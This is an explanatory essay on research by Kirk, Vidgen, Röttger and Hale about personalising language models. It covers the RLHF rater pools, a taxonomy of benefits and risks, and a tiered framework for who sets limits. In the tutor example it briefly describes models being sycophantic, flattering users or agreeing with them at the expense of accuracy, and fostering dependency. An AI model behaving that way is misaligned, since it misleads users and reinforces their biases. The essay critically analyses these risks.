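# Kirk, Vidgen, Röttger and Hale on the Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalised Language Models

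## Whose preferences shaped language models in early 2023

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that learn from text to predict the next word, and they underlie assistants such as ChatGPT. Before releasing one, a company usually trains it further to behave as people want, which researchers call alignment. In early 2023 companies did this once for everybody, so every user got the same defaults. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, asked what good and harm might come from adapting a model to each user instead, and who should set the limits.

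The preprint appeared in March 2023, when Hannah Rose Kirk, Bertie Vidgen, Paul Röttger and Scott A. Hale all worked at the Oxford Internet Institute, a social science department at the University of Oxford. They called their list of benefits and risks a "V1 edition" and planned to revise it after interviewing users, companies and policymakers. *Nature Machine Intelligence* accepted the peer-reviewed revision, *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024), on 5 March 2024 and published it on 23 April. By then Röttger had moved to Bocconi University. The article draws on published research and on products released since the preprint, and does not include the planned interviews.

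Both versions start from a complaint about how alignment worked in practice, and the complaint depends on some details of the method.

### How ratings become behaviour

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce the answers that human raters prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which had only learned to continue text, into the instruction-following model InstructGPT. About 40 paid contractors rated the answers.

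1. Contractors wrote model answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked them. From the rankings OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for how much the contractors would like it.
3. The language model answered another 31,000 prompts with no human rater involved. The reward model scored each answer, and a training algorithm shifted the language model towards answers with higher scores.

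The score has a precise meaning. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, an OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 to search the web before answering, scaled the scores so that the gap between two answers gives the probability that a rater prefers one of them. With r for an answer's score:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Each answer has one score, and the formula has no term for the rater. If half the raters strongly favour A and half B, the two answers get about the same score, and the disagreement is lost from the training signal.

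A small amount of this feedback has a large effect. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

### Aligned with what, and with whom

In the preprint, Kirk and colleagues complained that researchers used the word "alignment" for too many things. Some meant that a model follows instructions well, others that it reflects shared moral values. Researchers also differed in what they aligned models with. A developer can align a model with what people ask for, what they intend, what their choices show they prefer, what they would choose under ideal conditions, or what they value, and these often differ. Few projects were clear about whether their raters resembled the people who would use the model.

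The same four researchers took the complaint further that October. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) borrowed the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's term for words that everyone can endorse because nobody has fixed their meaning. "Aligned with human values" is such a phrase, but anyone collecting data on it has to decide what to measure and who defines it. They can measure a broad quality ("which answer is better?") or named traits such as honesty. Developers can then take a prescriptive approach, writing detailed guidelines and treating disagreement among raters as noise, or a descriptive one, letting raters apply their own understanding.

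Laboratories differed in how much guidance they gave their workers. Nakano and colleagues used the developer's judgement, giving contractors a list of criteria in order of priority, starting with whether an answer contained unsupported information. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mostly let workers decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful. Deciding which values a model should follow therefore involves deciding whose values to use, which the 2024 article treats as one of the most significant issues for the future of LLMs.

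### The tyranny of the crowdworker

Kirk, Vidgen, Röttger and Hale argued in their preprint that models followed the preferences of a small number of crowdworkers, people who do paid piecework through online platforms, most of them in the United States. They called this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". Later in 2023, they and Andrew Bean supported the claim with *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, a survey of 50 papers that had used human feedback to steer LLMs. Most of the projects employed fewer than 100 people to guide or evaluate the model. The typical rater was an English-speaking American aged 25 to 34 with a Master's degree. Only nine of the papers documented their raters well.

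The argument relies heavily on two figures from the laboratories themselves. Nakano and colleagues employed 56 contractors, and the top five supplied around half of the data. Roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data for Bai and colleagues.

The second figure, 80%, may describe one stage of the work rather than the finished dataset. Bai and colleagues report it while explaining how they recruited workers. They identified the most prolific workers on Amazon's MTurk platform and kept a select group based on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They also hired through a second platform, and they warn that the pool changed during the project. The InstructGPT contractors are an exception to the geographic pattern, since they lived mostly in the United States or Southeast Asia. Neither qualification makes these groups much more representative of humanity.

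The raters also often disagreed with one another. Two InstructGPT labellers made the same choice about 73% of the time, and the WebGPT figure was the same. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time when choosing between two answers, where random choices would match 50% of the time. To save money, OpenAI assigned most InstructGPT comparisons to just one contractor each, so for roughly one comparison in four, a different contractor would have trained the model to prefer the other answer.

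Training a model on the preferences of a small group does not necessarily skew it towards that group. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on labellers who had produced none of the training data, and these labellers preferred it to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group did. This is evidence against such a skew, at least for broad helpfulness. But Ouyang and colleagues called the experiment preliminary, and said that broader groups of users and questions on which people disagree needed more study.

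The evidence on contested questions points the other way. In the same month as the preprint, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research opinion polls to nine models and compared the spread of each model's answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. A score of 1 means a perfect match. OpenAI's davinci, which had no tuning on human feedback, scored 0.772 with very conservative respondents and 0.774 with liberals. The tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.661 and 0.721. Tuning had opened a political gap and worsened the match with both groups. The feedback-tuned models moved towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people, although they still gave conservative answers on some topics, such as religion. The newest model put more than 99% of its probability on approval of Joe Biden. No large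 group of people answers so uniformly, but a method with no room for disagreement might be expected to produce roughly this result. The study compares finished models, so it cannot show whether the raters, the guidelines or the training algorithm caused the shift.

### Already personalised, to somebody else

Kirk and colleagues concluded that LLMs were already personalised to their raters. If five people supply half of the data, a reward model largely learns what those five like. They called this "implicit personalisation" and thought it haphazard, because nobody had chosen the raters to represent the users and the raters followed narrow instructions from the developers.

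Ouyang and colleagues had conceded much of this point a year earlier. They wrote that InstructGPT followed the preferences of the labellers, the researchers who wrote the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room, and the customers whose prompts were used in training. OpenAI had selected those customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees.

Calling these models "personalised" is still a stretch, because a model fitted to 40 contractors who disagree a quarter of the time suits none of them in particular. But the claim about influence holds up. A few people shaped the defaults, and most users had no say in choosing them.

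The 2024 article uses "implicit" in a different sense, to describe signals that a system infers from a user's behaviour, such as cues in conversation or patterns in prompts. Explicit signals are those the user gives on purpose, through stated preferences, uploaded documents or ratings. Both kinds of signal provide information about the user of a released model, whereas the 2023 phrase refers to raters shaping a model before its release.

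### What personalised alignment means

Ouyang and colleagues had argued that no single system can satisfy everyone, so developers might train models that can take on the preferences of particular groups. Kirk and colleagues extended this idea to individuals. They use "personalised alignment" to mean that an LLM adjusts what it writes to the particular person using it.

In the preprint, Kirk and colleagues distinguish three kinds of personalisation. Value personalisation adapts a model to the user's ideology or moral outlook. Preference personalisation adapts it to narrower communication preferences, such as length, formality and technical level. In knowledge personalisation, the model remembers and uses facts about the user.

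The 2024 article adds a formula. An ordinary LLM writes one word at a time, and the probability of each word depends on the words before it:

p(w_t | w_1 ... w_(t-1))

Under personalised alignment it depends on the user, U, as well:

p(w_t | w_1 ... w_(t-1), U)

An ordinary model gives two people who type the same question the same probabilities. When U is added to the formula, the probabilities can differ from person to person. The practical choices are what U contains and how the system obtains it, which the notation doesn't specify.

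Kirk, Vidgen, Röttger and Hale describe three technical ways to personalise a language model. The one that needs the fewest resources is to begin every conversation with a standing instruction that describes the user or the style they want, which leaves the model itself unchanged. The second is to fine-tune the model on one person's feedback, which adjusts its weights to reflect that person's tastes. The third is retrieval, in which the system looks up and uses stored personal information, such as the user's files.

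Prompting and fine-tuning both have drawbacks as ways to personalise a model. Santurkar and colleagues tried a crude form of prompting, telling models to answer as a member of some group or giving them a short biography. Most models moved closer to the group's opinions, but only modestly, and the groups they had represented poorly were still represented poorly. Fine-tuning needs more data than one person will provide. The WebGPT contractors made about 21,500 comparisons, which took around ten minutes each, or some 3,600 hours in total, and no individual will do that for a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew how much feedback one person would have to give, or what to do about a new user who had given none. They suggested borrowing feedback from similar users, or letting people write down principles for the model to follow. By 2024 prompting looked easier, because Google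 DeepMind had expanded the amount of text a model can take in at once to 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), enough to hold a user's whole profile.

The definition of a personalised LLM widened between 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it meant a model that learned from a user's feedback on its outputs, and Kirk, Vidgen, Röttger and Hale mainly imagined many branches of a single model, one for each user, much as a recommender system works. The 2024 wording covers any adaptation to a user, even a paragraph of instructions.

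Personalisation here does not include choosing the ready-made model closest to one's community's outlook, because that model has not adapted to the person choosing it. Kirk and colleagues compare this choice to buying a suit off the rack, which may fit an average build very well, whereas a tailor cuts a bespoke suit to the wearer. They grant that many of the benefits and risks are the same when a small community picks a model made for it.

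Kirk and colleagues say they do not assume that users would, on reflection, endorse a personalised answer as being in their interest. Alignment research has often aimed at short-term preferences in a narrow task, such as which of two summaries reads better, and a system that relies on implicit signals does not prompt its users to reflect. Ouyang and colleagues had also noted that a company building on a model may want to maximise the time people spend on its platform, which is not necessarily what those people want.

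### Why they expected it soon

No widely used chatbot offered this kind of personalisation in March 2023, but the preprint gives five reasons to expect one soon. Two rest on precedent. Search engines, news feeds and shops already showed each visitor something different, and researchers had been personalising language software for a decade. A search of titles in the field's main archive found 124 papers on the subject. These precedents show little more than that personalisation is popular and possible.

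The technical argument is stronger. Michiel Bakker and colleagues had already trained reward models to predict what individual people would prefer, which is the step that personalisation requires. They then combined the predictions to find common ground, as part of a system that drafts consensus statements on moral and political issues. Kirk and colleagues also pointed to the spread of adapted models, with more than 140,000 on the sharing site Hugging Face, but noted that fitting a model to a field such as law or medicine is customisation, not personalisation.

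On 16 February 2023, weeks before the preprint, OpenAI published *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* after users had complained of political bias in ChatGPT. OpenAI explained that human reviewers rated possible outputs using company guidelines, and that the model generalised from their ratings. It promised better defaults and more public input into the rules. The company was also developing an upgrade to let users customise ChatGPT's behaviour "up to limits defined by society", which would mean permitting outputs that OpenAI itself strongly disagreed with. It warned that taking customisation too far could create "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". The post raised much of the problem that the preprint addresses, including the unanswered question of who defines those limits on society's behalf.

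Events soon supported the forecast. OpenAI went on to offer fine-tuning and specialised assistants, and in February 2024, a few weeks before the journal accepted the revised article, it announced that ChatGPT could remember a user's preferences and personal details from earlier conversations. Kirk and colleagues open the 2024 version with this announcement. In the preprint's terms, the memory feature is knowledge personalisation with some preference personalisation. It draws on past conversations, whereas Kirk and colleagues had first pictured a model learning from its user's ratings.

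## The list of benefits and risks, from the 2023 preprint to the 2024 article

Almost a year before ChatGPT gained a memory feature, Kirk and colleagues published a list of how such features might affect people. They call it a taxonomy and divide it into individual and societal levels, each with benefits and risks. They define a benefit as an opportunity or gain that the technology offers, and a risk as the probability that using it will harm people or restrict their freedoms and rights. The 2024 version has nine benefits and eleven risks.

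### How the researchers built the list

They began with two existing lists of harms. One came from DeepMind, where Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, described 21 risks in six areas, from discrimination to environmental damage. Kirk's team used the conference version of 2022. The other list covers algorithmic systems in general. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms into five themes:

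- representational harms, such as demeaning portrayals of a group
- allocative harms, where some people get less than their share of resources
- quality-of-service harms, where a system works worse for some groups
- interpersonal harms, such as harassment or surveillance
- harms to society as a whole

For each harm, Kirk and colleagues asked whether personalisation would make it worse or better. They also drew on studies of training with human feedback, earlier work on personalised language software, and research into older personalised technologies such as recommender systems, social media and targeted advertising.

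Neither list covers benefits, which Weidinger and colleagues said would need a separate analysis. Kirk and colleagues partly filled this gap in the preprint, where they describe five of their eight benefits as the "inverse" of harms in the earlier lists. For example, speakers of a minority dialect get worse service from a standard model, so Kirk and colleagues count it as a benefit that a model adapted to that dialect would remove this quality-of-service harm. This is a sensible way to find candidate benefits, but evidence that standard models serve these speakers badly doesn't show that personalised models would serve them well.

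The other three benefits (companionship, participation and productivity) have no stated counterpart in the harm lists. Addiction is the only risk that the preprint does not trace to either list.

### The 2024 version

In the 2024 article, Kirk and colleagues placed benefits and risks side by side because they thought the two were often closely connected. These are the entries for individuals:

| Benefit | How it would arise | Risk | How it would arise |
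|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The model predicts what users want sooner, so they need fewer prompts | Effort | Users do unpaid work by giving feedback |
| Usefulness | Answers suit the user's preferred style and draw on stored facts | Dependency | A more helpful assistant encourages overuse and blind trust, from which providers may profit |
| Respect for values | Answers reflect the user's own ethics and culture | Bias reinforcement | Feedback loops amplify what users already like and believe |
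| User autonomy | Users control how the model behaves and feel that it belongs to them | Essentialism and profiling | The system puts people into categories without their consent, using thin or demographic evidence |
| Empathy and companionship | Users feel understood, and so accept and trust the system | Anthropomorphism | Users attribute human traits to the model, confide in it or become attached |
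| | | Privacy | Personalisation needs personal data, which can leak or reveal too much |

And these are the entries for society:

| Benefit | How it would arise | Risk | How it would arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion and accessibility | Models adapt to disabilities, dialects and neglected languages | Access disparities | People who cannot afford or reach the technology miss its benefits |
| Diversity and representation | Models reflect many outlooks, so no single one dominates | Polarisation | People encounter fewer opposing views and separate into echo chambers |
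| Democratisation and participation | People from more backgrounds shape how models behave | Malicious use | People adapt models for abuse, fraud, disinformation or manipulative persuasion |
| Labour productivity | Better help for individuals raises output across the workforce | Labour displacement | More useful models automate more jobs |
| | | Environmental harms | Extra training, data storage and use raise environmental costs |

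Some of these benefits and risks are more closely linked than others. Usefulness and dependency have the same cause, as do productivity and displacement. Inclusion and access disparities are opposite outcomes, and which one occurs depends largely on price and quality. Participation and malicious use are linked even more loosely, in that opening a technology to more people also opens it to those who would abuse it.

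### One student and her tutor

A hypothetical example shows how the entries fit together. Marta, a first-year nursing student who studies in her second language, has an LLM tutor that stores facts about her and uses them in later sessions.

After a few weeks, Marta no longer has to explain that she understands anatomy but struggles with dosage calculations. Kirk and colleagues compare this gain in efficiency to personalised search, which helps people find things with fewer queries. They also expect the model to predict her intentions better, because she both asks the question and uses the answer, whereas a paid rater has to guess what someone else wanted. But Marta spends time correcting the tutor, and the company benefits from that work without paying for it, much as shops benefit from customers' reviews. Some users may also have to do more of this work than others. If the default settings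 suit native speakers, Marta has more to correct than they do.

The explanations suit her so well that she stops opening the textbook, which shows how usefulness can lead to dependency. Kirk's team worry that people will trust wrong answers, and that providers will try to maximise the time users spend with a product, as social media companies do to sell advertising. In the preprint, they observe that some risks come from a system that works poorly and others from one that works "too well". They could not tell which to expect until they knew how effective the technology would be.

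Marta then has to write an essay on assisted dying, which she opposes on religious grounds. A standard model might start from assumptions she does not share. The preprint's example is WebGPT, which favoured Western customs when asked what a wedding looks like. A personalised tutor can start from Marta's tradition, but it may confine her to it. If she gives high ratings to arguments she agrees with, she will see more of them. She also cannot rate arguments the tutor never shows her, which researchers on recommender systems call the "missing ratings" problem. LLMs are also prone to sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. A balanced tutor is still possible because, as Kirk and colleagues point out, a user can have a cultural reference point and also want to hear other views.

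Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that autonomy is a surprising benefit to list, because a large literature blames recommender systems and targeted advertising for reducing it. Their case depends on the user having more control. Marta gains autonomy if she chooses how the tutor behaves, but loses some if the software groups her with students who make similar grammatical mistakes and gives her simpler science. The preprint cites a project that inferred people's values from single remarks. It took "I miss my mum" as a sign that the speaker valued benevolence, and a parent's remark about forcing a daughter to sleep in her own bed as a sign of valuing power and conformity.

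The risks also depend on the source of the data. The 2024 article links implicit signals with profiling and invasions of privacy. Explicit ratings are more likely to strengthen selection bias, as in Marta's essay. A company that switches from one kind of signal to the other replaces some risks with others.

Before her exams, Marta tells the tutor about her panic attacks. Kirk and colleagues expect that more empathetic conversations will lead people to treat a model as human and therefore tell it more. They cite a study in which personalisation made people more willing to disclose personal information to a digital assistant, and reports of users "falling in love" with companions on the chatbot services Replika and Character.AI. The company behind the tutor now holds information about Marta's health. In the preprint, Kirk's team found it unclear how anyone could enforce a legal right to be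 forgotten against a model whose workings nobody can inspect.

In a footnote to the preprint, Kirk and colleagues judge that the risks of using personalised LLMs for mental health care or emotional support outweigh the benefits, mainly because of anthropomorphism, privacy and unequal access. They rarely weigh a benefit against a risk so directly. In the 2024 entry on empathy, they omit this judgement and suggest that personalised models might improve digital well-being, without explaining the change.

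### From one user to society

Kirk and colleagues draw a second link, between effects on individuals and effects on society. An assistant that keeps agreeing with its user can leave that person with distorted views, and if this happens to millions of people, society may become polarised. Similarly, small savings of time for many individuals could add up to a more productive workforce.

The step to polarisation requires the further assumption that people rarely meet opposing views elsewhere. Marta also hears from lecturers, classmates and patients. Her narrower essay would contribute to a divided society only if her tutor displaced much of that contact or made her less willing to listen.

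Personalised models could reduce or increase inequality. Marta's family could never pay for private lessons, so a cheap tutor that adapts to her narrows the gap between her and richer students. Kirk and colleagues describe two ways the gap could widen instead. If personalised models are very good but expensive, people without access fall behind. If they are mediocre but cheap, poorer people may have to rely on them while richer people keep their human experts.

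Marta's influence over her own tutor is an example of what the 2024 article calls democratisation, though the term suggests broader influence than she gains. She can change how her own copy behaves, but this gives her no say over the defaults, what other people's copies do, or the limits on her choices.

A criminal with access to the personal details that help the tutor could write Marta a convincing message about a failed exam and a fee for resitting it. Kirk and colleagues warn of fraud and disinformation that exploit intimate knowledge of the victim, and of political or commercial advertising aimed at individuals. They also expect some users to adapt models to produce abuse in bulk, and cite GPT-4chan, a model that generated extremely toxic language.

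Kirk and colleagues are inconsistent about who would lose work. In the preprint, they expected displacement to affect mostly minimum-wage and routine jobs, and thought demand for crowdworkers might change as users took over giving feedback. In the text of the 2024 article, they say that personalised LLMs may affect higher-income office jobs more heavily, unlike earlier automation. The table in the same article still lists minimum-wage, routine and crowdworker jobs.

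The environmental risk depends on how a company personalises its model. The separate branches that Kirk and colleagues imagined in 2023 would each need training and frequent updates. Kirk's team noted that an earlier OpenAI model for summarising text had taken 320 GPU-days to train with human feedback, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days. A tutor with a memory does not need its own training run. Its extra environmental impact comes from storing Marta's data, processing longer prompts and attracting more use.

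### What changed between the versions

The clearest change is that the 2024 article lists "respect for values" as a separate benefit. In the preprint, Kirk and colleagues included adaptation to users' values in a broad benefit called "utility", along with better prediction of what users want and adaptation to their preferences and knowledge. In the article, they moved prediction to "efficiency" and kept preferences and knowledge under "usefulness". Separating values helps because a tutor that writes shorter sentences raises few of the questions raised by one that adopts its user's position on assisted dying.

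They also renamed "addiction and over-reliance" as "dependency", although the 2024 description still mentions addiction. And "homogenisation and bias reinforcement" became simply "bias reinforcement", which removed more than a word. In the preprint, Kirk and colleagues had described three kinds of homogenisation, each with a parallel in recommender systems:

- Within one user: a person becomes more like their past self, because the system keeps offering material similar to what they chose before.
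- Across similar users: a person becomes more like others whom the system considers similar, because it uses their preferences to fill gaps in its knowledge.
- Towards the technology: everyone becomes more like the model's defaults, because the same underlying system still generates the text. Millions of people who write with ChatGPT might come to write alike.

For Marta, the first would mean essays that repeat her earlier arguments, the second essays like those of other religious students, and the third essays like everybody else's. Only the first remains in the 2024 entry, in a passing reference to an individual's taste becoming more uniform over time. Omitting the third matters because a model that draws everyone towards the same defaults makes people more alike, while echo chambers drive groups apart. A personalised model could do both, for instance by making people's prose more uniform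 and their politics more divided, but the shorter heading obscures that possibility.

The 2024 article also leaves out the notes that matched entries to the two earlier lists of harms. This makes it easier to read, but readers can no longer see which benefits were derived by reversing a harm.

### How much the list can support

Kirk and colleagues state that they do not rank the entries by probability or severity. A reader therefore cannot tell whether to worry more about Marta's privacy or the electricity her tutor uses. They leave the entries unranked because the effects depend on the technical method, how people use the product and the field they use it in, since medicine and law have their own professional rules.

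Other lists have the same gap. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) began a database of AI risks that held 1,725 entries from 74 documents by 2026, but it could not capture likelihood, severity or the interactions between risks. Weidinger and colleagues had used a simpler method than a full ranking, marking each of their risks as "observed" or "anticipated". Similar labels in Kirk and colleagues' list would have separated attachment to companion chatbots, which journalists had already reported, from polarisation caused by personalised LLMs, which was still a prediction.

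It is also hard to tell how much personalisation adds to risks that LLMs pose anyway. An ordinary chatbot can 
already foster dependence and replace workers. This matters because removing a memory feature would do little about a problem caused by frequent use. In a five-day trial at Google DeepMind, reported in *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) found that several changes in how people interacted with a model came mainly from repeated exposure.

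Many entries rest on analogies with older technologies, and the entry on polarisation shows how limited this support can be. Kirk and colleagues cite Allcott and Gentzkow's (2017) *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election* as finding that ideologically segregated social networks were an important driver of voting preferences. Its abstract reports a narrower finding, that people were much more likely to believe stories favouring their preferred candidate, especially if their social media networks were ideologically segregated. This finding is about which stories people believe, given the candidate they already prefer.

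Later research on social media is mixed. Nine months before the 2024 article appeared, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) published *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, whose title states its finding. The 2024 entry on polarisation mentions no contrary evidence. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed moved political opinion in a conservative direction, but a shift in one direction is different from a society splitting into separate bubbles. Neither result transfers directly to Marta's tutor, because a feed selects posts that other people have written, whereas an LLM writes a new answer for each user.

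Kirk and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that much of the preprint relied on "informed speculation". The interviews they had planned would have tested it by asking users about their priorities and concerns, companies about what they wanted to allow and what they could control, and policymakers about how personalised models fitted existing law. Without these interviews, the 2024 article includes no check by any of these groups on whether the list contains the right benefits and risks.

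Their defence is that waiting for evidence would make policy lag behind the technology. In the preprint, Kirk and colleagues gave the example of Britain's Online Safety Bill, which Parliament had still not passed more than a decade after social media platforms appeared. In *Large Language Models (LLMs)*, the Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of the article, Kirk, Hale and Vidgen (2024) added that researchers could best influence a technology while companies were still developing it.

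This is a good argument for publishing a speculative list in March 2023, when there was little to measure. It is a weaker reason for leaving out the interviews a year later, when companion apps already had users and OpenAI was adding memory to ChatGPT. But Kirk's team were right that conclusive evidence would be slow to arrive. In September 2026, Akbulut and colleagues, who cite the 2024 article as one source of concern about personalised LLMs, wrote that evidence was still scarce on how different methods of personalisation affect people's interactions with AI.

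## The limits on personalisation and who sets them

A list of risks does not settle what a company should forbid, or whether the company should decide. Kirk and colleagues mainly address the second question. Their framework specifies who may set limits and whose limits prevail in a conflict, but it mostly leaves what those limits are to whoever sets them.

In the preprint, Kirk et al. distinguish which aspects of a model's behaviour users may change from how far they may change them. Users could have complete freedom over tone and style. They could also vary a model's political views, but only within liberal democratic values, so nobody could have a fascist assistant. The rules on threats of violence might be the same for everyone.

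The limits are either restrictions or requirements. A restriction is something the application should not do, such as write hate speech on request. A requirement is something it should do, such as follow a company's style guide or present several viewpoints when someone asks whether cannabis should be legal.

### Three tiers

Kirk and colleagues divide responsibility among the parties to a typical LLM product. The model provider makes the model available, the application provider builds a product on it, and the end-user uses the product. OpenAI is both the model provider and the application provider for ChatGPT.

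| Tier | What it holds | Who is responsible | How the model might respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Immutable restrictions on content very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material or threats of sexual assault | The model provider, which must implement them | Usually refuse or block the request |
| Two | Optional restrictions and requirements, based on the values of whoever releases, controls or hosts the model | The model provider or the application provider | Give a warning, an explanation or an offer of support |
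| Three | The user's own requirements | The end-user | Adapt as asked, within the limits above |

A lower tier cannot override a higher one. If the model provider uses Tier One to block advice on making bombs, neither the application provider nor the user can unblock it.

The responses differ because Kirk and colleagues want few violations where serious harm is likely, and no more friction for users than the risk justifies. A request for child abuse material calls for more than a polite warning, while a user's crude limerick that breaks an office chatbot's house style doesn't warrant a flat refusal.

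A limit set by the maker of a popular model affects every product built on that model, which Kirk and colleagues call both an opportunity and a threat. They compare this power to "stacked moderation", Tarleton Gillespie's term for the influence that services have over the online platforms that rely on them. An app store, for example, can indirectly moderate a social network by banning it or restricting its use. A model provider has finer control, since it can block one kind of answer without affecting the rest of the product.

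The tiers don't settle conflicts between model providers and application providers, because both set policies in Tier Two and the rule against overriding applies only between tiers. In practice, the model provider will usually prevail because the application depends on its model.

### One joke, three tiers

Suppose someone asks a writing app for jokes about the president in the voice of an angry partisan radio host, and wants the app to keep that voice from now on.

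At Tier One, the model provider checks whether the content is probably illegal. In most democracies, a rude joke about a president is lawful. If the joke contains a threat to shoot her, the model provider must block it, whatever the app's owner or the user prefers.

Tier Two limits depend on the application. A company that sells to law offices might rule out partisan voices and offer a neutral version with a short explanation, while a satire site might allow them. Kirk and colleagues warn that employees may write abusive messages if their firm gives them full control, and that a model provider that imposes too many limits prevents application providers from adapting the model in useful ways.

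At Tier Three, the user chooses the party, the host's temper and the length of the jokes. These choices work on the satire site but not in the law-office app, however strongly the user wants them.

### The zone of personalised alignment

In the 2024 article, Kirk and colleagues kept the hierarchy but redrew it as overlapping regions. The first contains what models can do, the second what the law permits, and the third what an organisation allows. Users may adapt a model freely where all three overlap, which the article calls the "zone of personalised alignment". In set notation, for a company c operating in a country j:

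Z(c, j) = M(c) ∩ L(j) ∩ O(c)

M(c) is everything the company's model can do, L(j) is everything the country's law permits, and O(c) is everything the company allows. A behaviour is in the zone only if it belongs to all three sets.

The zone therefore differs between companies and countries. For example, a permissive company and a cautious one that allows only centrist politics might both operate in country A, while the permissive company also operates in country B, where insulting the president is a crime. Both companies' models are capable of everything in the table.

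| Request | Permissive company, country A | Cautious company, country A | Permissive company, country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the budget in plain language | In the zone | In the zone | In the zone |
| Mock the president in a partisan voice | In the zone | Outside: company policy | Outside: law |
| Mock the opposition in a partisan voice | In the zone | Outside: company policy | In the zone |
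| Incite genocide | Outside: law | Outside: law | Outside: law |

As models improve, M grows, and unless L or O shrinks, the zone can only stay the same or grow too, even if nobody has decided that it should. Law can also prohibit things that models cannot yet do. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a ban on dangerous content that covers a language in which models cannot yet produce it.

An intersection represents prohibitions well, because any one of them removes a behaviour from the zone, but it represents requirements less well. If the law requires a chatbot to give a warning that the company forbids, no answer satisfies both, and only the ranking of the tiers puts the law first.

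### Five philosophers and no verdict

The right size for the zone depends on how much weight individual freedom is given against other people's interests. Kirk and colleagues treat this as an old problem in political philosophy and sketch how five thinkers might approach it. Kant might support a private right to personalisation to protect autonomy, if the user acts on a principle that everyone could follow without contradiction and respects other people's dignity. Rawls might defend a right to have one's politics represented in a model's answers, as long as this does not threaten social stability. Mill's harm principle would permit any personalisation that does not harm others. Sandel and Habermas, whom the article treats together, might see the user as a member of a community and ask that personal choices strengthen the common good.

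These positions can lead to different verdicts on the same joke. Under Mill's test, a partisan joke that only its author reads is harmless and so permissible. Someone persuaded by Sandel and Habermas could reply that a country loses something when everybody has a private partisan radio host, even if no single joke does the damage. Kirk and colleagues do not choose between these positions and leave a fuller comparison to future work.

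### What the tiers take for granted

In the preprint, Kirk and colleagues say they expect enforcement always to be imperfect. Existing law is their only principle for deciding what belongs in each tier. They put illegal content in Tier One, but they do not explain which lawful content a company should restrict, or why one risk should be forbidden everywhere and another left to a company's discretion. They point out that Britain's Online Safety Bill ran into the same difficulty in early drafts, which treated illegal content separately from content that was "legal but harmful".

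The 2024 article does not fill this gap. Kirk and colleagues list business ethics, community norms, strategic priorities and profit as grounds on which an organisation might set its own limits, but do not rank them. Their example of acceptable politics is also looser than in 2023, when they suggested liberal democratic values as an outer limit. In 2024 they imagine one developer who lets users align a model with far-right or far-left values and another who permits only centrist positions, and their framework allows both. Yet in the same section they warn that an extremist model risks significant harm to society.

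The framework also relies on good faith. Kirk and colleagues assume that, at best, providers have commercial reasons to behave responsibly and, at worst, governments will make them do so. The first assumption is weak where providers profit from a risk, as they can when users become dependent on a model.

Open models are even harder to fit into the framework. Meta released LLaMA shortly before the preprint, and Kirk and colleagues accept that anyone with enough skill and computing power could build a personalised system on it. A person who runs such a system at home is model provider, application provider and user at once. The law still applies to that person, but no outside company can block the output.

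Auditing remains a problem because a personalised system keeps adapting and differs between users. An auditor's findings may soon be out of date, and may never have applied to other users. Kirk and colleagues hope to reduce the problem with Tier One limits that hold for every user and through every update. Auditing is somewhat easier with memory features than with the separate model branches they had in mind, because all users can share one underlying model. An auditor can test that model with invented user profiles, but cannot try every possible profile.

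### Risks that no single answer reveals

Some of the risks that Kirk and colleagues list would remain even if enforcement worked perfectly, because the tiers classify types of model response and many of the risks do not appear in a response.

Limits on outputs are suited to preventing malicious use, because a fraudulent message or a racist tirade is visible in the text and a provider can block it. They are less suited to harms that don't show in any single output. A company can keep a user's medical history for years without it ever appearing in the model's answers. A system that profiles its users can infer someone's religion and adjust its answers without disclosing it. Dependency builds up over hundreds of conversations, each of which may be friendly, accurate and acceptable at every tier.

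Kirk and colleagues note that personalised models would have to comply with data protection law. But under the tiers, nobody is responsible for limiting what a system stores, what it infers or how much use it encourages. In the 2024 article, they even include what a model remembers among the features that users might control with complete freedom. Their reason is that these features create few risks "to others", but in their own taxonomy the main risks of memory fall on the user.

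Limits on personalisation would not prevent every harm of this kind either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Concepts in AI Governance*, an issue brief on conversational AI, distinguishes personalisation from personality, meaning human-like traits such as friendliness or humour. The Forum warns that these traits can lead to manipulation, over-reliance and emotional dependency even in a chatbot that has no memory and uses no personal data.

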